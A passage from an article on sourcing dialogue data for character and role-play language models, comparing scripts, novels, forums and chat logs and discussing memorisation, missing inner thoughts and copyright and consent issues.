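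A base model fine-tuned on dialogue of this kind can evidently be blunt, and its replies don't sound much like an assistant's. At turn 12, the user asks for compensation, and the scripted supplier reluctantly offers a free consultant for two weeks. The model's supplier says, "You have to see it my way, too. We can't give discounts." Only 5 per cent preferred the model's reply. At turn 15, the model's supplier asks whether the user thinks he works for free, and 11 per cent preferred that reply.

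The model's supplier sounds tougher than the scripted, human-written one in places but concedes sooner. When the user complains about a missing feature at turn 8, the model's supplier suggests getting it from a different provider. At turn 19, the scripted supplier refuses to go below a 16 per cent price increase, while the model's supplier says he can't go below 15. That was the model's most popular reply, with 68 per cent choosing it. Two turns later, the model's supplier proposes to settle at 14, while the scripted supplier still wants to consult his colleagues.

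The comparison favours the script in one respect, because its author wrote the user's lines to answer the human supplier, and they stay the same whatever the model says. When the model flatly refuses at turn 12, the user still replies, "I appreciate the suggestion." Such mismatches may accumulate, which could explain part of the widening gap. Lu and colleagues repeated the test on three more scenarios with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge. It again preferred the human replies, but the gap's widening fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.067$).

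### One author at a time

Training on a single writer's work can remove machine-like prose even from an aligned model. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared passages by expert human writers with passages by models imitating well-known authors. Readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the human passages when the models had only a prompt with examples. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, such readers preferred the model's passages for both stylistic fidelity (odds ratio 8.16, where above 1 favours the model) and writing quality (1.87). General readers preferred them by a wider margin.

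According to a statistical analysis in the paper, the reversal came from the loss of detectable quirks, such as a high density of clichés. This result, like UserLM-2.0's, suggests that register is fairly easy to change with enough good examples.

However, the study measured readers' reactions to literary passages and didn't count concessions or test a character in conversation. A model trained on one novelist may also give every character that novelist's voice. A moneylender and a fisherman who both talk like Hemingway wouldn't use customer-service phrases, but a reader still couldn't tell them apart.

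### Scripts, forums and chat logs

One advantage of film and television scripts is that their lines were written to be spoken. Earlier projects gathered dialogue by hand. ChatHaruhi covers 32 characters, and a set drawn from the seven Harry Potter books has 1,191 conversations. Wang and colleagues automated the work because manual extraction takes human effort for every new source. Hand extraction keeps model-invented lines out of the data, unless someone later uses a model to enlarge the set. Scripts can also be noisy, and *RoleLLM* attributes its script-trained model's low scores to this noise.

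On role-play forums, two people take turns writing, and each controls a character. Their posts are closer than a novel to what a character model has to produce, because neither writer knows what the other will post. The person writing a villain has to respond to a hero who may refuse to cooperate. But the players want the game to continue, so they may avoid lasting defeats. Recent posts may also include text from chatbots, so a developer would need to sample the posts by date and check them like any other source.

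In chat logs, a model usually wrote the character's replies, which are the part that matters most. PIPPA (Personal Interaction Pairs between People and AI), for example, is a collection of role-play chats donated by users. People wrote the users' messages, and a model wrote the character's replies. Training a character model on those replies distills whatever model ran the service, including any habits it had.

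In logs of role-play between users and models, the users' messages may be more useful. Users often play characters themselves, such as a thief or a rival queen, and a developer could train a model to produce their messages, much as UserLM was trained on user messages from WildChat. But these users were still responding to a model, and its replies can influence what they write. For example, if the model plays a polite guard who offers no resistance, a user playing a thief has little reason to lie to him.

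### What a page of dialogue leaves out

Extracting dialogue from fiction can make a character seem more submissive than she is. Cersei's "Yes, septa" follows the thought "I hate you. I hate all of you." CoSER's training examples leave out thoughts half the time, and without them the model learns that a proud queen gives a meek reply. A detector might flag the line as contamination, although George R. R. Martin wrote it. Extraction can also lose irony, since a courteous sentence may be an insult only because the narrator has just explained what the speaker wants.

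Novels also have no user in the scene. Their characters talk to people with histories and motives, and nobody asks the villain to count fruit, changes the subject to football or asks to pause because the scene has become upsetting. CoSER trains its models to play the environment and predict who speaks next, which helps with scenes among several characters but gives the models no practice with a real player who doesn't follow the plot.

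Villains are scarce too, making up 2.6 per cent of the character portrayals in CoSER. Its developers also removed 602 messages and cut short 110 conversations for safety reasons. These cuts were a tiny share of the dataset, but some may have come from scenes that a villain needs. A developer could choose more crime novels or repeat the villains' scenes during training, at the risk that the model memorises a few memorable villains.

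Memorisation makes the results hard to interpret. CoSER 70B's version of Lysa speaks one of her best-known lines from the series, which Wang and colleagues credit to knowledge from pretraining. CoSER 70B averaged 60.75 on books left out of fine-tuning and 57.37 on books included in it. But the left-out books came from the same list of favourites, so Llama's pretraining data probably covered many of them, and most other models also scored higher on those scenes. In Gao and colleagues' test, revealing titles and names raised every model's accuracy. A model that plays Cersei well may be drawing on years of discussion about her, which won't exist for a character a game designer has just invented.

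### Whose books?

Most of the books that would make good modern training data are under copyright, and authors have brought many lawsuits over training models on their work. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* presents its findings as evidence on one factor in the US fair use test, the effect on the market for the original. If readers prefer a fine-tuned model's imitation to an expert's, the model could compete with the author whose books trained it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers and calls the process "style extraction". It warns of harm to writers' livelihoods but notes that copyright law doesn't protect style as such.

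Wang and colleagues release their processed data for research but withhold the full novels, and they tell users to obtain permission for derivative works. The processed data still contains long runs of the novelists' dialogue. Gao and colleagues release only derived records with the names removed, which leaves less recognisable text but doesn't replace the original writers' consent. Consent is also a problem with forum posts and chat logs, whose writers may have shared private fantasies with one partner and never expected a company to train on them.

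Books out of copyright avoid the legal problem, but their speech is old-fashioned. Developers could instead pay writers for new scenes, with consent and payment settled in advance. The writers could supply as many merciless moneylenders as the developer needs, and scenes with the kind of player that novels lack. Wang and colleagues consider human-annotated dialogue expensive and hard to scale, but Lu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on just 90 scenarios. The supplier their model played was blunt but gave way on price too soon, so commissioned scenes would need to show characters holding out as well as sounding tough.
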